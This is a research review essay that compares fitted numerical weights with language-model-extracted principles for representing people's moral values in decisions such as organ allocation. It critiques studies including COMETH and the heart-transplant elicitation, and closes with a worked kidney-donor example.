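A principle's score is the number of cases it gets right divided by the number it applies to plus 9. Adding 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in both of the two cases it applies to scores 2/11, or 0.18, while one that is right in 70 of 100 scores 70/109, or 0.64. The statements about values have no choices to predict, so the program favours groups whose members closely resemble each other and treats this resemblance as a sign of consensus.

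Bell and colleagues compared the resulting ten principles with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI in a survey of 101 people. Fifty-one people saw both complete lists, and 41 of those 51 preferred the new one for themselves. Forty preferred it for governing AI in the United States, ten preferred the other list and one had no preference. Forty-three rated the new list higher on moral grounding, two rated it lower and six rated the two equally. The new list also did better on coherence (25 to 9) and on whether a diverse community could accept it (25 to 10), although many people rated the lists equally on these questions.

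The other 50 participants rated individual principles without seeing the complete lists, and the advantage disappeared. The clearest difference, on fairness, favoured the older method. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution by how its principles work together.

The survey can't show that written reasons improved the principles, because half of the new list came from statements about values that the older method was never given. The older list covered only qualities such as clarity, detail and politeness, while the new one also covered bias and harmful information. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the new list. A fairer test would compare only the principles learned from choices, with and without the reasons. It would also check which set predicts new choices better, since the survey measured only approval.

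The reasons people give are also imperfect evidence, because explaining a choice can change a person's mind, as it did for some of the people interviewed about kidneys.

The new constitution still doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. One of its principles favors natural expression over rigid structure, and another favors detailed step-by-step instructions. When Bell and colleagues trained a language model on the constitution, they avoided the problem by using a single principle to judge each pair of answers. They picked it at random, with equal probability, and so never weighed one principle against another.

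### Adding priorities and weights

One option is to write down which principles take priority. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses a constitution with six principles, on honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy and fairness, and five rules for conflicts between them. Six principles form 15 pairs, so most pairs have no specific rule. If honesty and harmlessness both outrank helpfulness, for instance, the rules don't settle a conflict between honesty and harmlessness. The researchers also chose the priorities themselves instead of inferring them from people's choices. A strict priority can also be too crude, since ranking honesty above helpfulness would let a trivial gain in honesty outweigh any loss of helpfulness.

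Another option is to train the executor on people's judgements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn some of a person's ratings into a written description of that person's values. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the description, and tested it on people it had not seen in training. On four large datasets, the descriptions preserved more than 70 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the original ratings gave over knowing nothing about the person. One dataset contains moral judgements, but its "raters" appear to be individual values, not people. The trained model can learn how to balance conflicting values, but the trade-off rates are hidden inside it.

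Giving each written consideration a numerical weight makes the rates visible again. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), a language model scores each answer on a list of named features, and a logistic regression finds the weights that best predict people's choices. Findeis and colleagues call this a promising extension of their method. The extension requires turning words into quantities, but a principle such as "favour the patient who has waited longer" doesn't specify whether the tenth year of waiting counts as much as the first. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as having several priorities, each with its own utility function and weight, but doesn't study how to translate written priorities into such functions.

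In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used moral dilemmas to test a method that does attach weights to verbal descriptions. Each of 450 people made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. From these choices, the model estimated how much weight each person gave to ten dimensions that a language model had found and described, including privacy, tradition and social harmony. Its held-out accuracy was 8.1 percentage points higher than that of a model with ten random dimensions, which is a weak baseline.

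After each choice, participants in a second group also saw sentences describing what the model had inferred about their preferences. They could accept or remove each sentence, which let them correct a weight without seeing a number. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points compared with using only the choices. The corrections helped most when the model had few choices to learn from.

The researchers ran the same experiment with films. Accepting or removing sentences in the summaries of participants' taste didn't improve predictions, but participants clearly preferred the corrected summaries. People may therefore approve of a description of their values that predicts their choices no better than the one they reject.

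## Language models that propose features for a weighted model

A weighted sum makes trade-off rates explicit, which a list of principles does not, but someone has to supply its features. In several designs, a language model reads the cases and names the features, scores them, or both, and a statistical model fits the weights to people's answers. This spares researchers from coding thousands of texts by hand, but the language model then makes decisions that the designers used to make.

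In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) tested three versions of the idea, which they had first presented in a 2023 workshop poster. Their data were people's judgements of 148 short stories about breaking a rule, such as jumping the queue for a toilet because you are about to vomit. In the first version, GPT-4 read all the stories about a rule, listed the information that mattered most, and gave each story a value for every item. A linear regression then fitted the weights. The other two versions took their features from earlier psychological studies and used GPT-4 only to supply the values, which went into a regression in one version and an existing model of moral judgement in the other.

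One of those existing models is a small weighted sum. A stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, and the probability that people find this acceptable is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(offer − β × damage))

Here γ measures how consistent the judgements are, and β is a trade-off rate, the number of dollars that must be offered to make up for one dollar of damage.

| Who supplies the features and values | Accuracy | Average error |
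|---|---|---|
| Nobody (GPT-4 judges directly) | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 names and scores them | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Researchers name them, GPT-4 scores them, regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Researchers name them, GPT-4 scores them, existing models | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Researchers name them, people score them, existing models | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The error is the gap between the predicted and actual share of people who found an act acceptable. The combined methods predicted this share much better than GPT-4 alone, but were no better at predicting the majority's verdict. The regressions had an advantage because, unlike GPT-4, they learned from people's judgements. More surprisingly, the features GPT-4 proposed worked almost as well as the researchers'.

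### COMETH

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built a more elaborate system called COMETH, in which the language model proposes features only after people have judged the cases. They used GPT-4 to help prepare 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying for self-interest. Each of 101 participants, mostly French or Spanish, judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support". Participants judged single acts rather than choosing between options in a dilemma. COMETH pools their judgements, so it doesn't estimate individual weights.

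The system has four steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, and a program sorts the scenarios by action.
2. Within each action, a program groups scenarios that drew similar proportions of blame, neutrality and support. Morlat and colleagues call these groups moral contexts.
3. A language model reads the scenarios in each context and writes five short features for it. It then marks every feature as present or absent in every scenario.
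4. A statistical model fits weights to the features so that they predict a scenario's context. COMETH's verdict is the most common answer in that context.

One scenario reads: "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." Among the participants who judged it, 59 per cent answered "support", 24 per cent "neutral" and 18 per cent "blame", which corresponds to 10, 4 and 3 people. The language model summarizes the action as "shoots stranger". The program then measures how far these answers are from those in each existing context, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

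D = Σᵣ p(r) × ln(p(r) / q(r))

p(r) is the share of people who gave answer r to the scenario, and q(r) is the share in the context. The closest context has 59 per cent support, 33 per cent neutral and 8 per cent blame, so D is about 0.06. This is below the limit of 0.12, so the farmer scenario joins that context. If D had been above the limit for every context, the scenario would have started a new one.

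Morlat and colleagues tuned the limit on simulated scenarios with 1,000 answers each, so it is strict for a scenario with only 17. Even if such a scenario fit its context perfectly, D would exceed 0.12 by chance about one time in eight. The program later merges contexts that become similar, which removes some of the unnecessary ones.

In the third step, the language model marks "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker" as present. The weighted features give the five contexts scores of 1.02, 0.44, −0.27, 0.74 and −1.69. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities, with 38 per cent for the farmer's own context and 28 per cent for the next most likely one. COMETH therefore predicts "support", which matches the majority.

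But the scenario doesn't mention an armed attacker, and the only person known to have a gun is the farmer. The language model either invented a threat or applied the phrase to the wrong person. Whether the stranger was armed would matter a great deal to most people judging the farmer.

COMETH's weights also differ in meaning from those in a model of choices. They measure how much a feature helps to identify a context rather than how strongly it counts for or against an act, so their ratios are not moral trade-off rates. The predictions still depend on the fitted weights, without which average agreement with the majority falls from 59 to about 27 per cent.

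### How fair the comparison is

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matches the majority judgement in about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 30 per cent for language models that judge the scenarios directly. They used three models, from Mistral, Llama and Qwen. Picking one of the three answers at random would match 33 per cent of the time, so the models' direct judgements look no better than guessing.

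Much of the problem is formatting. Llama failed to return one of the three permitted answers in 35 per cent of cases, and Mistral in 8 per cent. The detailed results average 44 per cent, not 30, but they seem to count these failures as matches. With one prompt, Llama scores 100 per cent on euthanasia although it never gave a permitted answer. Subtracting the failures brings the average to 30 per cent. That is a reasonable score for a system that has to answer in a fixed format, but it is weak evidence of how well the models judge morality.

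Qwen, the largest of the three, always used the right format, so it gives a cleaner comparison. The table averages its results over the prompts. The table also shows results with features that the researchers assigned by hand when they wrote the scenarios, and how often the most common answer in a scenario's true context matches the majority.

| Action | Qwen directly | COMETH with Qwen | Hand-made features | True context known |
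|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% | 44% | 94% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% | 94% | 98% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% | 32% | 78% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% | 20% | 92% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **59%** | **59%** | **90%** |

COMETH's lead shrinks to 14 percentage points, and Qwen on its own does better for three of the six actions. Even this comparison favours COMETH, because it learns from participants' answers and Qwen is given none. A fairer test would give Qwen some judged scenarios first, and would also include the simple rule of always predicting the most common answer for each action.

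Feature discovery also used the test scenarios. Morlat and colleagues cross-validated the weights by repeatedly fitting them to 48 scenarios and testing them on the other two. But the language model wrote the features after reading contexts built from all 50 scenarios and people's answers to them. Some of its features for stealing, such as "bicycle for transport" and "communications gear", look like descriptions of single scenarios. To prevent this leak, the researchers would have to set the test scenarios aside before forming the contexts, then have the model write new features for every round.

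The researchers chose the hand-made features before anyone had judged the scenarios, and these features also average 59 per cent, so the leak may not explain COMETH's overall score. But the same result means that the language model's features were no better on average than the researchers' own. The last column shows that grouping the scenarios loses relatively little accuracy. Most errors arise when COMETH predicts the context from the features, especially for lying.

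### Whether the scores are right

Named features are easy to read, which can make their scores look more trustworthy than they are. Morlat and colleagues print the scores for a scenario in which a father steals food to feed his starving children, and call them consistent with what a person would say. The language model reasonably marked "food for family" and "urgent need" as present, but it also marked "from neighbors", "from warehouses", "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria", "during disaster" and "winter essentials", none of which the scenario mentions.

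If such errors were random, they would mostly weaken the weights, but systematic errors are worse. If a language model tends to mislabel people who get shot as attackers, the weight on "armed attacker" will partly reflect that bias, and readers will attribute the bias to the participants.

A language model's scores can be more accurate than people's own estimates and still predict their moral judgements less well. Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4 estimated the cost of repairing Hank's damage quite precisely, while people often overestimated it. In another experiment, about overfishing, GPT-4's estimates of the consequences, unlike people's, matched the researchers' calculations. Yet the model of moral judgement made larger errors with GPT-4's estimates (0.13 on average) than with people's (0.06), because people base their judgements on how they see the situation.

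This also affects the estimated weights. Suppose someone's utility falls by 0.01 for every dollar of damage, and they think a $100 window costs $200, so breaking it lowers their utility by 2. A model that uses the true price will infer a weight of −0.02 per dollar, twice the real one. Researchers therefore need the facts as respondents understood them to estimate the weights, and the actual facts to apply those weights to a new case.

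Models can also overlook relevant features. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) asked six language models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of scenarios, and had other people compare the answers in pairs. On published scenarios, every model did as well as the public or better. The researchers then wrote new scenarios with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, and three of the models did worse than the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning a comparison with a human answer fell from 53 to 41 per cent.

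The human answers were harder to beat because each was the best of several for its scenario, and newer models may do better. The judges also picked whichever answer they thought was better, so style may have influenced their choices. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which finds the features in one-sentence scenarios will find them in a patient's full medical file.

### Finding features in preference data

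Other researchers have applied similar designs to much larger datasets of choices between chatbot answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used Claude 2 to brainstorm features, from which the researchers selected 24. GPT-4 then scored the answers on these features, and a Bayesian logistic regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices in about 15,000 comparisons. The paper warns that some of these estimates may be unreliable. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) automated the search for features and fitted a weight to each of 50. The feature "focuses on human behavior and nationality" had a weight of −0.122, but because it combines two topics, the weight can't show whether people disliked discussions of behaviour, of nationality or of both.

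*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe features that a neural network has already found. Agrawal and colleagues had used a neural network's predictions to find gaps in a simple Moral Machine model, but had to describe the missing features themselves. Movva and colleagues break down the difference between the embeddings of two answers into 32 features, using a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each example with only a few active features. About four are active in a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. A logistic regression then estimates each feature's effect on people's choices, controlling for length.

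Before the last step, the researchers have a second language model apply each description to 300 new pairs, and they keep a description only if the results correlate significantly with the feature. This check is useful but weak, because with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass. It can therefore miss most of what the feature measures and still be kept.

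Across seven datasets, a model using the features achieved on average 67 per cent of a less interpretable model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices. A language model classified 60 per cent of these explanations as matching at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore seem related to people's reasons, though a third of explanations matched by chance.

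The weights in such models are often hard to interpret as trade-off rates. Movva and colleagues standardize their features, as does *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, so each weight gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a feature. If the same people saw a dataset with more varied answers, the standard deviation would grow and so would the weight, even though the people's preferences hadn't changed.

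### Who controls the list

Designers who have a language model name the features still write its instructions. Morlat and colleagues told the model to write exactly five features per context, to avoid moral terms such as "justified" and "unfair", and to leave out features that could equally describe other contexts. An illegal protest could therefore have the feature "during civil unrest" but not "against an unjust law". The last rule should also exclude considerations that matter in every context, such as a death. One of the three prompts even included sample features for theft, such as "survival motivation", although stealing was among the tested actions. The wording of the prompt can matter a lot. With Mistral, COMETH's agreement with the majority on lying to support someone ranged from 20 to 50 per cent depending on the prompt.

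The language model can influence the weights as well as the features. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), it ranks the features by importance, and the ranking sets the prior on a person's weights. Features lower on the list get a narrower prior, which keeps their weights closer to the starting value. As with partial pooling, the effect is strongest when the person has answered few questions. If someone cares about a feature that the model ranked last, their answers have to provide more evidence before the estimated weight reflects that.

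Because the features have names, people can in principle reject them, but most of these systems don't give them the chance. COMETH doesn't have participants review its list. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people accept or remove statements about their own preferences, such as that they value privacy, but removing that statement left privacy as one of the ten dimensions. Another group of participants could change the model's estimate of how strongly they felt about a dimension. These changes raised accuracy on moral dilemmas by only 2.3 percentage points, about half the gain from accepting or removing statements.

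Movva and colleagues let designers choose which features get personal weights, so a chatbot can learn that someone prefers paragraphs to bullet points without learning to repeat that person's political views. They also found that users of one website tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved a model's safety score by 37 per cent without reducing its overall performance, but the researchers, rather than the users, decided which preferences to overrule.

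A hospital could let patients and the public decide which features should count. A language model might read people's comments on kidney allocation and propose "has a steady job" as a feature, and a panel could then vote on whether to count it. If the panel rejects it, the designers should keep it while they fit the model and set its weight to zero afterwards, as with any forbidden feature. They would also need people to check a sample of the language model's scores, because if it marks patients as wealthy for having steady jobs, employment will still affect the ranking through the wealth feature.

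## Weights and principles compared on new cases

A hospital that wants to apply people's values has to decide about patients those people never saw. The heart-transplant study provides the most direct evidence on whether numerical weights or written reasons work better for this. Its participants compared allocation policies by six outcomes. Some also typed reasons for their choices, which let Zilberstein and colleagues test whether a language model that read them predicted further answers better than the fitted weights did.

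### Predicting people's answers

Thirteen of the 26 participants gave at least one explanation. Each of these people answered ten check questions, and the weights correctly predicted 82.3 per cent of their answers. The researchers then tried three language models in three set-ups. In the first, the language model was given only a person's earlier choices and explanations. In the second, it was also given the person's fitted weights, the answer those weights predicted and the gap in utility that produced the prediction. The third used the weights alone when the gap was above 0.1, and the second set-up otherwise.

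| Language model | Choices and explanations | With fitted weights added | Language model for close cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The weights scored 82.3 per cent, slightly above the best of the nine other scores. The percentages fit a total of 130 answers, of which the weights got 107 right and the best language-model method 103. The split most favourable to the weights would be four questions that only they got right and none that only the language model got right. Two equally accurate methods would produce a split that uneven by chance one time in eight. The study therefore doesn't show that the weights are more accurate than a language model that is given them. There is stronger evidence that they are more accurate than language models without them, since the best of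 those got only 95 answers right.

The set-up in the last column differs from the weights only in close cases, so the language models must have got six to ten fewer of those cases right than the weights did. Their instructions were to override the weights when a person's reasons pointed the other way, especially if the gap was small. They could also predict "too close to call", which participants chose on only 12 of the study's 260 check questions, so they may have got some answers wrong by predicting too many ties.

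The test favoured the weights in several ways. The researchers fixed the six outcomes in advance, and the questions and the language models' instructions covered only those. In the instructions, the researchers also converted each comparison into six differences on a common scale and asked for the relative weight of each, in effect asking the language models to estimate a regression without calculating it. A participant who had typed even one comment counted as having explained their choices.

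The procedure also picked its questions to narrow down linear weights. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates such procedures, including cases where a person decides by a short series of yes-or-no tests. It concludes that choosing questions adaptively saves effort only if the assumed model suits the person's reasoning. In the heart study, someone who reasoned in steps would have answered questions designed for someone who adds up weighted considerations.

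Participants who explained their answers were also easier to predict. For the 13 people who gave no explanation, the weights predicted only about 69 per cent of answers correctly, a figure implied by the overall accuracy of 75.8 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that those who wrote explanations were more engaged and so more consistent. If so, the people whose choices are hardest to predict may also be the least likely to explain them in writing.

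These predictors read a person's comments and guessed the next answer, without writing or following a list of principles. The study therefore tests whether explanations add anything to weights. A method that first extracts principles could do better or worse.

Other tests cover parts of the comparison. GPT-4 did about as well as the weighted models on the rule-breaking stories, except in predicting how many people would approve. Sorensen and colleagues found that written descriptions of people's values generally predicted less well than the ratings they were based on. Putting values into words therefore loses information, though fitted weights might lose as much.

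In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models run experiments in ten simulated settings, one of which used Moral Machine dilemmas. Each language model then explained its findings in words to a second language model, which used the explanation to predict new outcomes. Letting the first model fit a statistical model before writing its explanation did not reliably improve the predictions. But this conclusion covers all ten settings together, and the participants were simulated, so it is weak evidence about people.

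The best argument for weights is that they can be estimated from few answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that weighted models predicted Moral Machine choices very well even with small samples, whereas a neural network predicted poorly at first and overtook them only with much more data. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest total utility for two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, if all we know is that improving an outcome never makes a policy worse for either person. By assuming a weighted sum, they could estimate each person's six weights with about 40 questions.

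The best argument for language is that it brings in knowledge of which differences people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes rather than a name that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a statistical model with both features can't distinguish these explanations from one choice.

An experiment on moral dilemmas compared ten dimensions named by a language model with the ten along which the descriptions of the options varied most. The named dimensions captured only 58 per cent as much of the variation, yet weights on them predicted people's choices better. With films, the two sets did about equally well. In the dilemmas, the language model improved the predictions by supplying better features, but the predictions still came from a weighted sum of those features.

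### New combinations and new considerations

A case can be new because it combines familiar features in a new way or because it contains a consideration that the feature set lacks. Held-out accuracy measures performance only on new combinations, since the held-out questions come from the same survey as the rest. The heart study's check questions, for example, all used the same six outcomes, so a language model could not have scored better by noticing an unexpected fact.

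Weighted sums are well suited to new combinations of considerations. If a respondent has judged some patients with dependents and others with long waits, a weighted sum can score a patient with both. The prediction will be good if the respondent adds the two considerations together.

Sometimes, however, a combination of features matters beyond what each feature contributes separately. Agrawal and colleagues count more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations of the basic Moral Machine features, far too many to examine one by one. A principle can include a combination directly, as in "count dependents only if the patient is young". Two of the people interviewed about kidney patients described rules like this. A weighted model can include the same combination as an extra feature, but someone has to think of it first.

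Cases that raise new considerations are harder. Suppose a hospital has estimated that a respondent gives a weight of 0.5 to each dependent, 0.2 to each year of waiting and 0.1 to each year of life gained. Two patients now need the same kidney. Patient A gave a kidney to a stranger years ago, and A's remaining kidney has since failed.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 0 | 1 |
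| Years waited | 2 | 3 |
| Years of life gained | 12 | 12 |
| Once donated a kidney | Yes | No |
| **Utility** | **1.6** | **2.3** |

The model predicts that the respondent would choose B with probability 0.67, the same as if A had never donated. The hospital cannot tell from the output that the model leaves out a possibly important fact. Collecting more answers to the original questions would not help, because no patient in them was a former donor.

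If the designers had included past donation as a feature without asking anyone about it, a Bayesian model would have to rely on its prior for that feature's weight. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 2, the probability of choosing B would fall from 0.67 to about 0.60. The lower confidence is reasonable, but the model would still favour B.

Now suppose that the hospital has a list of principles instead:

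- Favour the patient with more dependents.
- Favour the patient who has waited longer.
- Favour people who have made a serious sacrifice for someone else.

A language model could apply the principle about sacrifice to A, even if the people it came from had never thought about kidney donors. But the other two principles favour B, and the list includes no measure of how much a past donation counts. A majority vote would choose B by two to one. A priority vote depends on how accurately each principle predicts choices, and no recorded choice involves a former donor. A language model would pick one of the patients, but the trade-off rate behind its answer would not come from the respondent.

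The weighted model at least shows which number is missing, the value of a past donation. The respondent would favour A if it were worth more than 0.7, or 3.5 years of waiting. To estimate it, the hospital could ask the respondent to compare a former donor with otherwise identical patients who have waited longer. If the respondent is indifferent when the other patient has waited five years longer, the donation is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. Patient A's utility then rises to 2.6, and the model predicts that the respondent would choose A with probability 0.57. The American lung score already has a weight of this kind for candidates who were once living donors, because its designers included that attribute.

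So a hospital needs people's own words to notice the consideration, and further comparisons to measure how much weight they give it. Open conversations can reveal such considerations early. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model had five minutes to ask a person when, if ever, they think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and then had to predict their judgements of new cases. In such a conversation, people can raise points that no designer had listed, such as whether the baker was about to throw the bread away.

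Broad features can also cover unforeseen facts. Some participants in the kidney-exchange survey suggested "contribution to society", and a feature with that name could include past donations. Someone would still have to decide whether a donation counts as a contribution, and how large a contribution it is. Applying a broad principle about sacrifice requires the same kind of judgment.

### What a reader can check

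If a hospital publishes a weighted sum, anyone who has a patient's data can calculate the same score, for example by adding 0.5 for each dependent. But the weight does not show whether the feature's label is accurate.

One of the ten dimensions in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model of moral dilemmas is called "privacy". Actions that involve public exposure score low on it, and actions that avoid public scrutiny score high. An employee's decision to report fraud to a newspaper would probably score low, so someone who approves of it could end up with a low weight on "privacy" even if they care a great deal about keeping medical records confidential.

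Readers can't recompute the privacy score by hand either, because it comes from an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A weighted model that uses features like this is less transparent than one whose features are much easier to check, such as years on a waiting list.

By contrast, a principle such as "Favour people who have made a serious sacrifice for someone else" is easy to understand and argue about, but patient A can't tell from it whether to expect the kidney. It can even be unclear whether a principle applies. For their original principles, Clifford and colleagues found that two language models agreed about this 83 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the same model answered twice.

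An executor may also use considerations that aren't on the list. In the same study, a majority vote of the principles matched 69.5 per cent of the choices used to select them, but only 60.7 per cent of new choices. When a language model applied the same principles, the drop was much smaller, from 66.4 to 64.5 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the researchers selected the principles to make the majority vote accurate. But Clifford and colleagues also argue that a language model can add missing criteria and settle conflicts using its own preferences. Some of the accuracy then comes from the model rather than the principles. This helps if the aim is to predict choices, but it means the published list explains those choices less completely.

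These differences affect what a patient can contest. A patient who loses out under a weighted sum can check the inputs, find that the hospital recorded the wrong waiting time, and work out whether correcting it changes the result. With a list of principles, the patient can object to a principle, but to challenge the decision they would also need to know how the executor resolved conflicts between principles. A language model's written justification may not settle this, because another run could resolve the conflicts differently and justify that result just as fluently.

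### Whether extracting principles avoids imposing features

One attraction of extracting principles from choices is that nobody has to write a feature set before people answer. But the objection to feature sets was that designers decide what can count before respondents have a say, and this can still happen in at least three ways when a language model extracts the principles.

The cases in the survey limit which principles the language model can infer from people's choices. If no patient is a former donor, for example, the model can't infer a principle about donation, however large its vocabulary.

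In the heart study, the instructions also gave the language model examples of patterns to look for, including a preference for equity over efficiency and a willingness to accept longer journeys for better survival. These examples probably make the model more likely to interpret an ambiguous comment as a concern for equity. In COMETH, by contrast, Morlat and colleagues told the language model to avoid moral terms.

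Finally, the language model may supply the considerations itself. Wojtowicz and colleagues had one write reasons for choosing each option in a dilemma and condense them into ten dimensions. This happened before any participant had made a choice, so the participants' choices determined only the weights on the dimensions. One dimension is "informality", which few people would probably name if asked what matters morally. The researchers did not check the dimensions against an independent list, and they acknowledge that the dimensions may reflect the model's biases.

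One argument for extraction is that it is less likely to leave out an important consideration at the start. A language model can propose far more considerations than a research team would, generating hundreds of candidate principles from a few hundred choices. Some methods also use reasons that respondents wrote themselves.

However, the remaining selection is harder to notice, because if a language model tends to describe choices in terms of efficiency, the resulting principles look as if they came from the respondents. When researchers leave dependents out of a feature set, a critic can find the gap by reading the list and knowing who made it.

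Designers can measure part of this influence by repeating the extraction with different language models and instructions. They could then attribute to respondents only the principles that keep appearing. Agreement would not prove that respondents hold those principles, because language models with similar training may make the same errors.

A stronger check, similar to parameter recovery, would be to simulate respondents who follow a known rule, such as favouring former donors unless the other patient has waited five years longer, and test whether the extracted principles match it. Researchers could also ask real respondents an open question about what matters and compare the answers with the extracted principles. Weighted models need this comparison too, since they can also leave out things people care about.

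### Choosing between them

Weights are the better choice when similar decisions recur often, people can measure the relevant features, and the survey varies those features enough to reveal trade-off rates. Most organ allocation meets these conditions. Many candidates differ in the same few respects, and a small difference in score can decide who gets the organ. Weights are also better when each person can answer only a few dozen questions, or when patients must be able to verify the result.

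Principles are more useful than weights when nobody yet knows which considerations matter, or when every case brings different facts, as on a hospital ethics committee. They work best if people will read them and make the decision themselves, because those people can then discuss conflicts between principles openly instead of leaving a language model to resolve them. Principles also suit absolute prohibitions. "Never take race into account" needs no trade-off rate, and giving race a weight of zero would not show that considering it is forbidden.

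Neither a weighted model nor a language model is safe to use alone for final decisions in cases with unforeseen considerations. The weighted model would ignore patient A's past donation, and the language model would give it a value that nobody had chosen. A hospital could instead rank patients by weights and have staff, perhaps with a language model's help, flag facts in a patient's file that the features don't cover. A committee would then decide the flagged cases. If former donors kept appearing among them, the hospital could add past donation as a feature and estimate its weight by asking people to choose between patients who differ in it.
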